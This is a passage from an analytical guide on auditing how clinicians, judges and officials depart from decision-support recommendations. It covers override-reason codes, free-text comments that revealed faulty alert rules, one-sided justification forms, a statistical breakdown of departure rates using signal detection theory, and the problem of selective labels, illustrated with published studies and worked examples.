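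The 84,911 entries in the "not related" category are the best evidence of careless clicking. Many sites used one menu for every kind of medication alert, so a doctor who saw an interaction warning could answer that the patient had no such allergy. Wright and colleagues suggest that some users pick the top item or a random one to get on with the order. A few entries in this category may still be sensible, since one of its codes, "Will cancel the NSAID" (a type of painkiller), could be a good reply to a warning about that painkiller.

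The "not related" count also misses every careless click that landed on a plausible option. Suppose 4 of a menu's 16 options cannot apply to the alert, and those four make up 5% of entries. If careless users click evenly across the menu, about 20% of all entries are careless, and three quarters of those look reasonable. The estimate does not hold if careless users always click the top option, which is another reason to shuffle the menu.

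### What organisations want reasons for

Wright and colleagues list four common purposes for collecting reasons. A reason can document that the prescriber knew about the danger, which may matter in a malpractice case. A pharmacist can read it and see that the prescriber has considered the interaction, without having to call. Having to give a reason may make prescribers think again. The collected reasons may also show which alerts need fixing.

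Each purpose requires something different from a recorded reason. A lawyer defending the hospital can use a justification that the doctor thought of afterwards, provided it is true. Someone repairing the alert needs to know why the doctor overrode it. A pharmacist needs to receive the reason, but Wright and colleagues say that override reasons rarely reach pharmacies outside the hospital. Wright and colleagues did not test how well the recorded reasons served any of the four purposes.

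The most common reasons also tend to be promises. Choosing "Will monitor" does not order a blood test, and at nine of the ten sites the doctor had to order one separately. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease, recorded 742 overrides. In 661 of them, or 89%, the user promised to repeat the measurement, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. An auditor can tell whether users kept these promises only if the decision record includes later actions. Similarly, choosing "Defer to pharmacist" does not necessarily notify the pharmacist.

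Other codes only restate that an override took place. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. The entry was "physician approved override" in 43% of them and "no overridden reason selected" in 38%, so about four in five entries gave no explanation. Users also typed 13,461 comments, of which 68% were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Two pharmacists who reviewed a sample of the overrides judged about 79% of them appropriate, so a poor recorded reason does not necessarily mean a poor decision.

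An "other" option helps only if people explain themselves. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined 496 overrides in primary care. Doctors chose "other" in 98 of them and typed an explanation in 18 of those 98.

### The 2024 taxonomy

Hospitals that each write their own menu of override reasons cannot easily compare results. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) proposed a common set of categories for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). "PC CDS" means patient-centred clinical decision support, which includes tools that patients use themselves. The team gathered reasons from 30 articles and six organisations, sorted them, and revised the result after interviewing experts. The taxonomy has six domains and 27 subdomains.

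| Domain | Examples of recorded reasons |
|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | "Received at outside facility"; "Palliative care" |
| The advice arrived in the wrong context | "I have not yet seen the patient"; "I am not the attending physician" |
| The recipient disputes the evidence | "Physician objection to guidelines"; "Consulted with Radiology" |
| The recipient worries about health outcomes | "Benefit outweighs risk"; "Potential side effects" |
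| The advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | "Cultural concerns"; "Fear of discomfort or results" |
| The advice is inconvenient or unfeasible | "Cost concerns"; "Equipment or supplies not available" |

The domains are useful because each calls for a different fix. If most overrides of an alert fall under context, the hospital can show the alert later or to someone else. If most fall under evidence, someone should reread the guideline. The taxonomy also singles out "patient refuses" as a poor category, because a refusal over cost needs a different response from a refusal out of fear.

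Boxwala and colleagues intend the categories for analysts, who translate each hospital's codes into them and can make mistakes in doing so. Boxwala and colleagues list "contraindicated" as a reason why advice does not apply to a patient, while Wright and colleagues list it under agreement with the alert. Both readings make sense, because the meaning depends on the alert. If the software recommends a drug, a doctor who enters "contraindicated" is rejecting the advice because the drug would be unsafe. If the software warns against a drug, a doctor who enters the same word seems to be agreeing with the warning. The two schemes also classify "per protocol" differently. Boxwala and colleagues treat it as a dispute over evidence, and Wright and colleagues treat it as someone else's responsibility. An analyst therefore needs the wording of the alert next to the code.

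The taxonomy sorts the reasons people state and explicitly excludes the underlying fault. If a doctor rejects advice because of an allergy the software missed, the taxonomy records the allergy. Someone would have to investigate separately to find out that another clinic never entered it in the chart. The six domains also have no category for meaningless entries such as "Gjgfh". Boxwala and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally validate the taxonomy, that they worked mainly from coded reasons, and that none of the articles they found on decision support tools covered tools for patients.

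### Complaints that found broken alerts

Free text is messier than codes, but it can identify a fault precisely. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student reading override comments noticed that some were angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then tested whether such comments could be used to find faulty alerts. All the alerts followed hand-written rules.

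Over nearly two years, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule, 4,868 in all, and checked them against patients' charts and the logic of the rule. A second reviewer checked the conclusions. The reviewers classed 62 rules as broken, 13 as working but open to improvement, and 45 as sound. The 75 broken or improvable rules made up 62.5% of those reviewed and 27% of all the rules in use.

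Typed comments can give clues to why an alert is wrong that a code such as "inaccurate warning" would leave out. One alert prompted doctors to consider a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one. A user typed "He is on beta blocker!" The patient was taking carvedilol, which the drug database listed under "alpha/beta blocker", a class missing from the rule. Another alert warned of low or missing potassium results in patients on digoxin. It misfired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the blood sample was spoiled) where the rule required a number. After a repair, that alert appeared 474 times a week, down from 977.

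Aaron and colleagues also looked for a quicker way to find the faulty rules, and found that the tone of the comments was a better guide than their frequency. Since 75 of the 120 rules had faults, a random pick of 20 would contain about 12 faulty ones, but the 20 rules with the most comments per alert contained only 8. Ranking the rules by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation put 16 faulty ones in the top 20, and a simple machine-learning classifier put 17 there. The hospital chose to email every comment to the maintenance team daily, with the irritated ones highlighted, because the comments averaged only 25 characters and staff could read them all.

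The count of 62 broken rules needs careful interpretation because Aaron and colleagues called a rule broken if it misfired even once in the sample, so a rule that works 99% of the time could qualify. But they did not review the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those may also have been faulty. Comments also can't reveal an alert that fails to appear when it should, because users then have no window to type in.

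*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, a later study by Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), shows what happened when staff read comments routinely. It covered two US health systems whose users left 623,270 override comments between January 2019 and June 2022. At one site, a user answered a warning about a missing beta blocker before heart surgery by typing that the patient had already received one. The drug was carvedilol again, and after the team added it to the list, the alert appeared 97% less often.

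That fall is fairly strong evidence that the stated fault was a cause, since removing it removed most of the warnings. But not every comment reports a fault. Rubins and colleagues classified a sample of 200 pieces of feedback, half of them override comments. In 19%, the user said the alert had fired wrongly; in 14%, the user said it had reached the wrong person; and in 22%, the user explained a clinical exception, such as a patient going home that day.

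Both studies concerned rules that somebody could open and correct, for example by adding carvedilol to a list of drugs. A machine-learning model has no such list. A comment could still show that the model received wrong data, but a developer would not know what to change after reading "this patient is not septic".

### Causes the doctor does not know about

Reason fields also depend on people knowing why they disagreed. Han, Pan and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of disagreement themselves in *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience*. They gave 27 Chinese physicians the records of 531 women who had had surgery for early breast cancer. For each woman, three physicians decided on chemotherapy, radiotherapy, hormone therapy and targeted drugs. They decided alone first and then read a report from CSCO AI, a system built on Chinese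 patient data, guidelines and expert experience.

The physicians' first answers differed from the system's in 1,265 of 6,372 decisions (19.9%), but they gave those answers before seeing its advice, so the disagreements were not departures. Han and colleagues attribute 862 of the disagreements (68.1%) to different treatment strategies and 126 (10.0%) to physicians who missed or misread important information. One physician overlooked that the cancer had reached a lymph node and did not recommend chemotherapy, but reviewed the case and changed the plan after reading the report.

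Han and colleagues attributed the other 277 (21.9%) to physicians' errors in assessing whether their own decision matched the system's. This suggests that many of the 277 were not real differences over treatment, although the paper counts all 1,265 as discordant. If none of the 277 were real differences, the disagreement rate would fall to 15.5%. The 862 may also be too high, because the study counted a physician as disagreeing when she chose a treatment the system listed as its second-level recommendation.

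A reason menu would probably have missed the last two groups. A physician who overlooks a lymph node doesn't know she has done so. She would sincerely enter a reason such as "chemotherapy not indicated", and an auditor who counted codes would record the oversight as a difference of medical opinion. Comparing the reason with the input snapshot could reveal the mistake.

### Whether having to explain changes the choice

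The best evidence that a demand for reasons can change decisions comes from a randomised trial with 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*). In some practices, which received "accountable justification", software prompted clinicians for a written justification when they ordered an antibiotic for a respiratory infection. They were told that it would appear in the patient's record, and that the record would read "no justification given" if they wrote nothing. Cancelling the antibiotic order closed the prompt.

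Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices with the justification prompt, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. After adjustment, the prompt accounted for a fall of about 7 percentage points. Most of the raw drop would therefore have happened anyway, but the remaining effect is large for an intervention that only added a text box. The effect also faded after the prompts stopped. In a follow-up by Linder and colleagues (2017), the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next year, while the control group's rate continued to fall. Clinicians seem to have been responding to the demand for a reason more than changing their habits permanently.

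The trial can't show which part of the demand worked, the effort of typing a reason or the chance that colleagues would read it. A private menu with a "will monitor" button takes little effort and exposes little to colleagues, so it may not have the same effect.

The trial also tested the demand for written reasons where it was most likely to help, since antibiotics do nothing for the viral infections the trial targeted. Having to give a reason makes it harder to depart from a recommendation whether or not the recommendation is right, so it will also discourage people from correcting wrong ones.

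A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a defendant's risk score, which came from a points checklist rather than machine learning, when setting bail. The law made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, and judges who departed from it had to give a reason. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges set money bail less often after the law. They also departed from the default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Having to give a reason did not prevent that difference. The study cannot isolate the effect of the requirement, because the score, the default and the duty to explain took effect together.

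### The Home Office's one-sided form

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for immigration decisions or enforcement action. The charity Privacy International obtained training materials for IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. The materials refer to recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens living in the UK. According to the charity's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

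Privacy International argues that this design pushes officials with targets and backlogs towards rubber-stamping. The Home Office told the *Guardian* in November 2024 that IPIC is rules-based and doesn't learn from data, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. This reply doesn't address the uneven workload. The Home Office has also refused to give details of the recommendations, saying that migrants could use them to game the system.

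The antibiotic trial makes the criticism plausible, since written explanations changed decisions there. But Privacy International's evidence concerns the tool's design, and includes no figures on how often officials reject recommendations or whether they would do so more often if accepting and rejecting took equal work. Officials also have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection, which is a problem for people the tool has wrongly flagged.

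Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office on 18 August 2025. Its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists the complaint and its annexes but no ruling.

### Asking for reasons when people agree

The obvious remedy for a one-sided form is to ask for a reason whether the person accepts or departs from the recommendation. Disagreeing would then take no extra work, and auditors could compare the two sets of reasons to separate causes from justifications. A fact that people cite as often when they accept as when they depart explains little about why they depart. Asking for both might also reveal acceptances made out of habit, like those in Singh and colleagues' example.

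Requiring reasons for agreements as well as departures adds more work the more often people agree. Users in the ten-site study accepted only about 9% of the interaction alerts, so asking for reasons on acceptances too would have added roughly a tenth to the number of requests. The city office in the inspection example, however, had 100 departures and 900 agreements. At a minute per reason, explaining the departures takes less than two hours, and explaining everything takes nearly 17. Staff who have to justify 900 routine agreements will also soon start entering meaningless text such as "CCCC".

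A random sample seems better for routine work. The office could select one case in ten and ask for a reason whatever the inspector decides, which would yield about 90 explained agreements and 10 explained departures. Ten departures are too few to learn much from, but it is safer to collect for longer than to sample departures at a higher rate. With a higher rate, inspectors would know that disagreeing makes the form more likely to appear, which would again push them toward agreeing. Where a decision can badly harm someone, as a deportation can, a sample is not enough, because the person affected should get a specific reason every time.

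If the software tells inspectors a case is in the sample before they decide it, the office can also use the sample as a small randomised trial, comparing how often inspectors depart from the recommendation in sampled cases and in the rest. A clear difference would show that having to explain changes their decisions, but not whether it improves them.

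## What the departure rate shows and what it hides

The simplest figure an auditor can compute from a log is the departure rate, which is the number of departures divided by the number of recommendations that staff saw and could have followed. The inspection office in the earlier example departed from 100 of 1,000 recommendations, so its rate was 10%. The same rate can result from excellent judgement or from none at all. A very low rate alone therefore does not prove that staff approve whatever the computer proposes, and a very high one does not prove that the tool is useless or the staff careless, although people often interpret the rates this way.

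### Which cases to divide by

Suppose a hospital admits 5,000 patients in a month. Its software displays a recommendation for 1,000 of them, and doctors respond on screen to 400 recommendations and reject 80 of them. Those 80 rejections are 1.6% of admissions, 8% of the recommendations shown, and 20% of the recommendations doctors answered. All three figures are accurate, so a supplier could quote the lowest and a critic the highest.

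The 8% figure comes closest to the definition, but it needs correcting. The 600 unanswered recommendations may include further departures, as with ignored CDS Hooks cards, and the auditor should exclude any recommendation that nobody could have followed.

A case should also count toward the departure rate only if staff were able to depart. If a system lets police officers raise a risk level but not lower it, they cannot depart from a recommendation of the highest level. Including such cases makes the officers look more compliant than they are.

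### One rate, two very different offices

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong by some stated reference standard. Let h be the share of those wrong recommendations that staff depart from, and f the share of right ones that they depart from. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 1,000 × e are wrong, and staff depart from a fraction h of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − e) are right, and staff depart from a fraction f of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives the departure rate, D:

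D = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The log gives the departure rate, D, but calculating the other three quantities requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Two offices with the same tool and the same departure rate can therefore differ widely in the other three.

| Out of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations | Careful office | Random office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (e = 0.10) | 100 | 100 |
| Departures from wrong recommendations | 90 (h = 0.9) | 10 (h = 0.1) |
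| Departures from right recommendations | 10 (f ≈ 0.011) | 90 (f = 0.1) |
| Departure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of departures that were right | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong final choices | 20 | 180 |

The random office could get its results by rolling a ten-sided die and departing from the tool's recommendation whenever it came up 1. Following the tool every time would have produced 100 wrong choices. The random office's departures add more errors than they remove, while the careful office's departures eliminate four fifths of the tool's errors.

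An auditor who knows D and has a rough idea of e can still set limits on h and f. Staff cannot have caught more errors than the number of times they departed from the advice, so h is at most D/e. If a tool is wrong 20% of the time and staff depart 5% of the time, they caught at most a quarter of its errors. Similarly, f is at least (D − e)/(1 − e). If staff depart from half of a tool's advice and only 10% of it is wrong, they rejected at least 44% of the good advice.

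### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that the departure rate mixes together. One is how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the other is how willing they are to accept advice in general. Langer and colleagues applied the theory to AI advice in 2024, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built a model on their approach. In this model, following right advice is a "hit" and following wrong advice is a "false alarm", so the hit rate is 1 − f and the false-alarm rate is 1 − h. The two measures are

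d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A negative c means a tendency to accept advice, and a positive c a tendency to reject it. The careful office has a d′ of about 3.6, and the random office has a d′ of zero. Both have a negative c, since both accept most of what they see.

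Berger and colleagues estimated these quantities from ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When their own answer differed from the AI's, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. People were somewhat better than chance at telling when to switch, but they mostly kept their own answer.

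The same averages give a departure rate. The AI disagreed with the person in 34% of all cases, and was right in 21% and wrong in 13%. Under the model's assumption that people never abandon an answer they share with the AI, they departed in about 24% of all cases (0.21 × 0.66 + 0.13 × 0.80), and about 43% of those departures were right.

Fewer departures can also accompany better decisions without anyone becoming a better judge of advice. Berger and colleagues compared ordinary advice with a setup in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement between the first person and the AI. On their averages, this setup led to final decisions against the AI in roughly 12% of cases, about half as often as ordinary advice did. The second person rejected wrong AI answers less often (47%, against 80%) but accepted right ones far more often. Because the AI was right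 77% of the time, overall accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher. Where people are more accurate than the tool, accepting more of its advice would tend to lower accuracy.

The Home Office's one-sided form would probably act mostly on c, since it gives officials no help in recognising bad advice.

### "Staff almost never depart, so they rubber-stamp"

Three European public systems have become standard examples in this argument. All three use fixed scoring formulas, and none of the sources describes them as learning from cases while in use.

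VioGén estimates the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. Spanish police tick items on a form, and the resulting score determines how much protection she gets. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) also reports about 95%.

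RisCanvi rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and staff use it in decisions about parole and prison leave. About a hundred "validators" check the ratings. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, one official estimates that the validators' rating matches the tool's in "95% of cases, if not more".

Poland introduced a scoring system in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 profiles.

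Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* draws the obvious conclusion: since officers keep the score 95% of the time and protection depends on it, the decision "is being left to an algorithm". Martínez Cristóbal, of Madrid's Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, makes a similar case about both Spanish tools and blames automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. To get from the rate to that conclusion, the argument needs four premises:

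1. Staff really did accept nearly every recommendation.
2. They had the authority, time and means to change it.
3. A good many of the recommendations were wrong.
4. Someone who examined the cases properly would have noticed.

The published rates may understate how often staff disagreed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that Polish staff had ways of working around the algorithm "without overtly correcting it". Any who changed answers on the form, like the caseworker in the earlier example, would count as having accepted the tool's advice. The VioGén figure's weakness is its age. Spain had changed the system five times by March 2019, and the 2019 version nearly doubled the number of high-risk ratings. Officers may respond differently to the stricter scores.

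In the Polish case, the weakest premise is that clerks were free to depart from the tool's recommendations. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, describes rules that made it difficult to change a person's category, and AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks lacked time and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The clerks also do not seem to have trusted the tool. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. This was still a failure of oversight, but training clerks to be more sceptical would not have fixed it, because they were already sceptical.

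Whether many recommendations were wrong depends on the reference standard, as the figures for RisCanvi show. A 2014 report found that 77% of the inmates who reoffended had a medium or high rating, and that 57% of those who did not reoffend had a low one. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures fit a group of 1,000 inmates in which about 110 reoffended, 25 of them rated low, and about 890 did not, 383 of them rated medium or high. That makes 408 errors. If validators changed 50 ratings in every 1,000, they corrected at most 12% of the errors. Government sources have since told the newspaper Ara that the tool succeeds 75% to 80% of the time, which would raise that maximum to between 20% and 25%. Both calculations count a medium rating as an error when the inmate does not reoffend, which is harsh, since most people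 at medium risk should not reoffend.

Even if the ratings were often wrong, staff could catch the errors only if they knew something the formula did not take into account. Few Spanish officers have specialist training in gender violence, and an officer who knows only what is on the form may have no good reason to change the score. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. Similar accuracy alone would not explain 95% agreement between the experts and the tool. Two independent judges who are each right 75% of the time would agree on only about 63% of yes-or-no questions (0.75² + 0.25²). To reach 95% at that accuracy, the experts and the tool must make mostly the same mistakes, which could happen if the tool rates cases as the experts would, or the tool must be influencing the experts.

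The rates therefore support only the claim that, if these tools are wrong as often as the Catalan figures suggest, most of their errors remain uncorrected after human review, whatever the reason. To show that staff rubber-stamp the advice without examining the cases, an auditor would need the judgements staff made before seeing it, or a direct test of h. An organisation could test h by placing some files with deliberately wrong ratings in a training copy of the system and counting how many staff correct. Twenty such files would be enough to distinguish an office with h at 0.9 from one with h at 0.1, like the two above.

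A higher departure rate would not prove good oversight either. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that those requiring "meaningful" oversight gave no standard for recognising it. He also cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Green regards most of these departures as harmful. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which the departure rate cannot establish.

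### "Staff nearly always depart, so the tool is useless or they are careless"

The complaint about medication alerts is the opposite. Users at the ten US organisations studied by Wright and colleagues overrode 91% of about 3.1 million drug-interaction warnings.

Calling users careless assumes that many of those warnings were right. If half were right, users overrode at least 82% of the right ones, which would be alarming. If 91% were wrong, users who made no mistakes could have produced the same override rate. These cases look the same in the log, though pharmacists who reviewed samples of medication overrides elsewhere judged most of them appropriate.

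An overridden warning can still change what a doctor does, so overrides alone don't show that the tool is useless. In about 45% of the coded reasons in that study, doctors promised monitoring or an adjusted dose. A doctor who overrides a warning but orders an extra blood test because of it has still benefited from it. To measure this effect, an auditor needs both the later orders and a comparison group that saw no warning, because some doctors would have ordered the test anyway.

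Users also heeded about 9% of the warnings, or roughly 280,000. Whether those justify the other 2.8 million interruptions depends on how much harm the heeded warnings prevented and how much attention the rest used up. At the same 91% override rate, most hospitals would keep the system if one heeded warning in a thousand prevented a death, but they should switch it off if nearly all the heeded warnings led doctors to swap one safe drug for another.

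### A fall from 87.64% to 33.29%

Organisations often want to lower a high override rate, and a large fall looks like success. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest falls, from 87.64% to 33.29%, and presents it as a sign that its framework improves the match between AI diagnoses and clinicians' assessments.

In the study, Yu and colleagues had a language model, Qwen 2.5, diagnose 6,689 past heart and circulation cases from a Boston hospital. A formula scored each diagnosis with a weighted sum of the model's stated confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the hospital's records, and a mark for length. If the score fell below a threshold, the program counted the diagnosis as "overridden". No clinician accepted or rejected any of the diagnoses. The team adjusted the weights and thresholds over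 several rounds, and the override rate fell.

Suppose the model rates its own explanation as moderately clear, which sets the weights at 0.6 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 0.1 for length. A diagnosis with marks of 0.7, 0.2 and 1.0 on these measures scores 0.58. The program overrides it because the threshold for such cases is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.55, the program would accept the same diagnosis for the same patient. The formula in this form also could not run on a new patient, because it needs the recorded diagnosis for comparison.

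By itself, the fall shows only that fewer diagnoses were rejected under the final settings than under the first ones. In the formula, D can fall because the tool makes fewer errors (e), because reviewers stop rejecting good advice (f), or, much worse, because they stop catching bad advice (h). The published tables give override rates but not the share of accepted diagnoses that were right, so they can't show which happened. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their rates with those of real physicians, and the fall should not count as evidence about clinicians' trust until they do.

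### Splitting the total

Breaking a departure rate into parts rules out some explanations for it, though it does not reveal h and f. The most useful splits are by direction, decider, confidence and type of case.

The inspection office's 10% departure rate combines departures in two directions. Staff skipped 20% of the buildings they had advice to inspect (60 of 300) and inspected about 6% of those they had advice to skip (40 of 700). If violations are dangerous, the skipped inspections deserve attention well before the extra ones. Direction is critical for the US judges that Green describes, because departures towards detention and towards release have opposite effects on defendants.

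Breaking the departure rate down by decision-maker shows whether departures are spread across the office or concentrated in a few people. A rate of 5% could come from 100 clerks who each depart from one recommendation in 20, or from five who depart from every recommendation and 95 who never do. In Poland, practice varied between job centres. In many areas the computer's recommendation was in effect the decision, while elsewhere it was one part of a wider assessment. The national rate of about 1% does not show this variation.

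A tool's confidence is informative if it is well calibrated, meaning that recommendations marked as 90% certain turn out right about 90% of the time. Staff who can tell good advice from bad should then depart more often where confidence is low. If they depart equally often at 60% and at 95%, they may be choosing almost at random, though they may also have information the tool lacks. In Yu and colleagues' results, override rates fell from 99.3% at 70–79% confidence to 48.1% at 80–89% and 1.7% at 90–99%, but this pattern was largely built in because confidence was part of the score that decided the overrides.

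The tables are more useful as a warning about pooling diagnoses with different confidence levels. The program overrode 49.3% of the diagnoses with moderately clear explanations and only 14.9% of those with the clearest, but most of that gap comes from confidence. About 97% of the moderate group had confidence of 80–89%, while two thirds of the clearest group had 90–99%. Among diagnoses with 80–89% confidence, the override rates were 49.9% for the moderate group and 42.3% for the clearest. If the clearest group had had the moderate group's mix of confidence levels, its override rate would have been about 43%.

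Pooling can even reverse a comparison. Suppose two caseworkers each decide 1,000 cases.

| | Anna's departures | Ben's departures |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases | 45 of 900 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Complex cases | 40 of 100 (40%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| All cases | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 246 of 1,000 (24.6%) |

Ben's overall departure rate is almost three times Anna's, but Anna has the higher rate in both kinds of case. Ben's overall rate is higher because he handles most of the complex cases, where both of them depart more. A manager using overall rates to look for staff who ignore the tool would call in Ben.

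Comparing similar cases addresses this problem, but each split leaves fewer cases in each group. In Yu and colleagues' data, the diagnoses with the least clear explanations had the highest override rate overall (73.9%) but the lowest (0%) among diagnoses with 90–99% confidence. The 0% is based on only 16 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%, so it is weak evidence of another reversal.

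## Judging departures by outcomes that are only partly observed

Later outcomes are an attractive reference standard because they do not depend on an expert's opinion. Examples include whether a building turns out to have a blocked fire exit, whether a defendant comes to court, and whether a borrower repays. These are usually also the outcomes the organisation wanted the tool to improve.

But judging a departure this way requires knowing both the outcome that followed the person's choice and the one that would have followed the recommendation. The log can contain only the first, and for many departures it contains neither.

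### Selective labels

A defendant in a cell cannot miss court. If a judge detains him against a tool's advice, the court's records will never show whether he would have come back for trial. Similarly, an applicant whom a bank turns away cannot default on the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because they can see them only in cases where somebody made a particular choice. (In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer for a case.)

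*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) uses bail as its example of partly observed outcomes, and Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studies the same problem in hiring and medical diagnosis. A firm, for example, learns how long an applicant would stay only if it hires her. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes the problem in child protection, where an agency sees the outcome of a hotline call only if a worker decides to investigate.

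Whether an auditor can see the outcome of a departure depends on the departure's direction, a problem known as selective labels. If a judge releases someone against advice to detain, the auditor can see whether that person came to court, but if she detains someone against advice to release, the auditor cannot see whether that person would have come. An audit that counts only visible outcomes will therefore catch mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions, and a judge who knows this can protect her record by detaining more people.

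*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool scores an arrested person's risk from their age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release without payment. According to the counts in the 2024 preprint, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and departed from it in 232. In 162 of those, the judge released someone for whom the tool recommended cash bail, so the auditor can see what the person did after release. In the other 70, the judge set cash bail when the tool recommended release, so the auditor can't see what the person would have done if released without payment. Some of those people may have paid and gone free, but their behaviour on bail doesn't show how they would have behaved without it.

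When a doctor departs from a treatment recommendation, whether by giving or withholding treatment, we can't observe what would have happened if the doctor had followed it. If a doctor declines a recommended drug and the patient recovers, the chart records the recovery, but the patient might have recovered sooner with the drug. The choice of treatment affects the outcome itself, as well as which outcome we can observe. Bail decisions have some of this problem too. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a new crime if released, even someone who would commit it despite the bail. Their preprint describes earlier work that separates "preventable" cases, where detention prevents the offense, from "risky" ones, where the person offends either way, and "safe" ones, where the person never does. Telling these groups apart requires stronger assumptions.

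### The inspection example completed

The inspection office can now add outcomes to its table.

| Tool's advice | Staff's choice | Buildings | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Inspect | 240 | 120 (50%) |
| Inspect | Skip | 60 | Unknown (x) |
| Skip | Inspect | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Skip | Skip | 660 | Unknown |

The staff departed from the tool's recommendations by skipping 60 recommended inspections and making 40 others. To judge those departures, a manager needs to compare the 12 violations the staff found in the 40 buildings with the number they missed in the 60. Comparing the 50% with the 30% doesn't show that the staff choose worse than the tool, because both chose the 240 buildings, so the results there don't favor either.

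The staff found 132 violations in 280 inspections. If they had followed the tool, they would have found 120 + x in 300. Their departures therefore gained 12 − x violations, which is positive only if x is below 12, meaning that fewer than a fifth of the recommended buildings they skipped had violations. The 660 buildings that were neither recommended nor inspected don't affect this comparison, though they do affect how many violations the city missed in total.

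The staff also made 20 fewer inspections than the tool recommended. If x is 15, following the tool would have found three more violations, but at a lower rate per inspection (45%, against 47% for the staff). The tool does better than the staff on both measures only if x is at least 22. The office should therefore decide which measure it cares about before it learns x.

Suppose it then picks 20 of the 60 skipped buildings at random, inspects them, and finds 3 violations. At that rate, the 60 would contain 9, which suggests the departures helped. But the 95% confidence interval for x runs from 3 to 20, which includes 12. If x were 12, a random sample of 20 buildings would contain 3 or fewer violations about 37% of the time.

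Even if the office checked 40 of the 60 skipped buildings and found 6 violations, it could not rule out the break-even number, 12. An office this small might as well inspect all 60, or combine several rounds of checks. If every row had ten times as many buildings, finding 30 violations in a random 200 of the 600 skipped buildings would be just enough to rule out the new break-even number, 120.

A random check is the most direct remedy for selective labels, but staff who choose the 20 buildings themselves may pick the ones they feel surest about. Inspectors may also inspect buildings they chose more thoroughly than buildings an auditor sent them to, which would make their own choices look better. A court can't release a random sample of the people it considers dangerous to see what they do, so auditors often have to work with the outcomes that ordinary decisions reveal.

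### Three questions about departures

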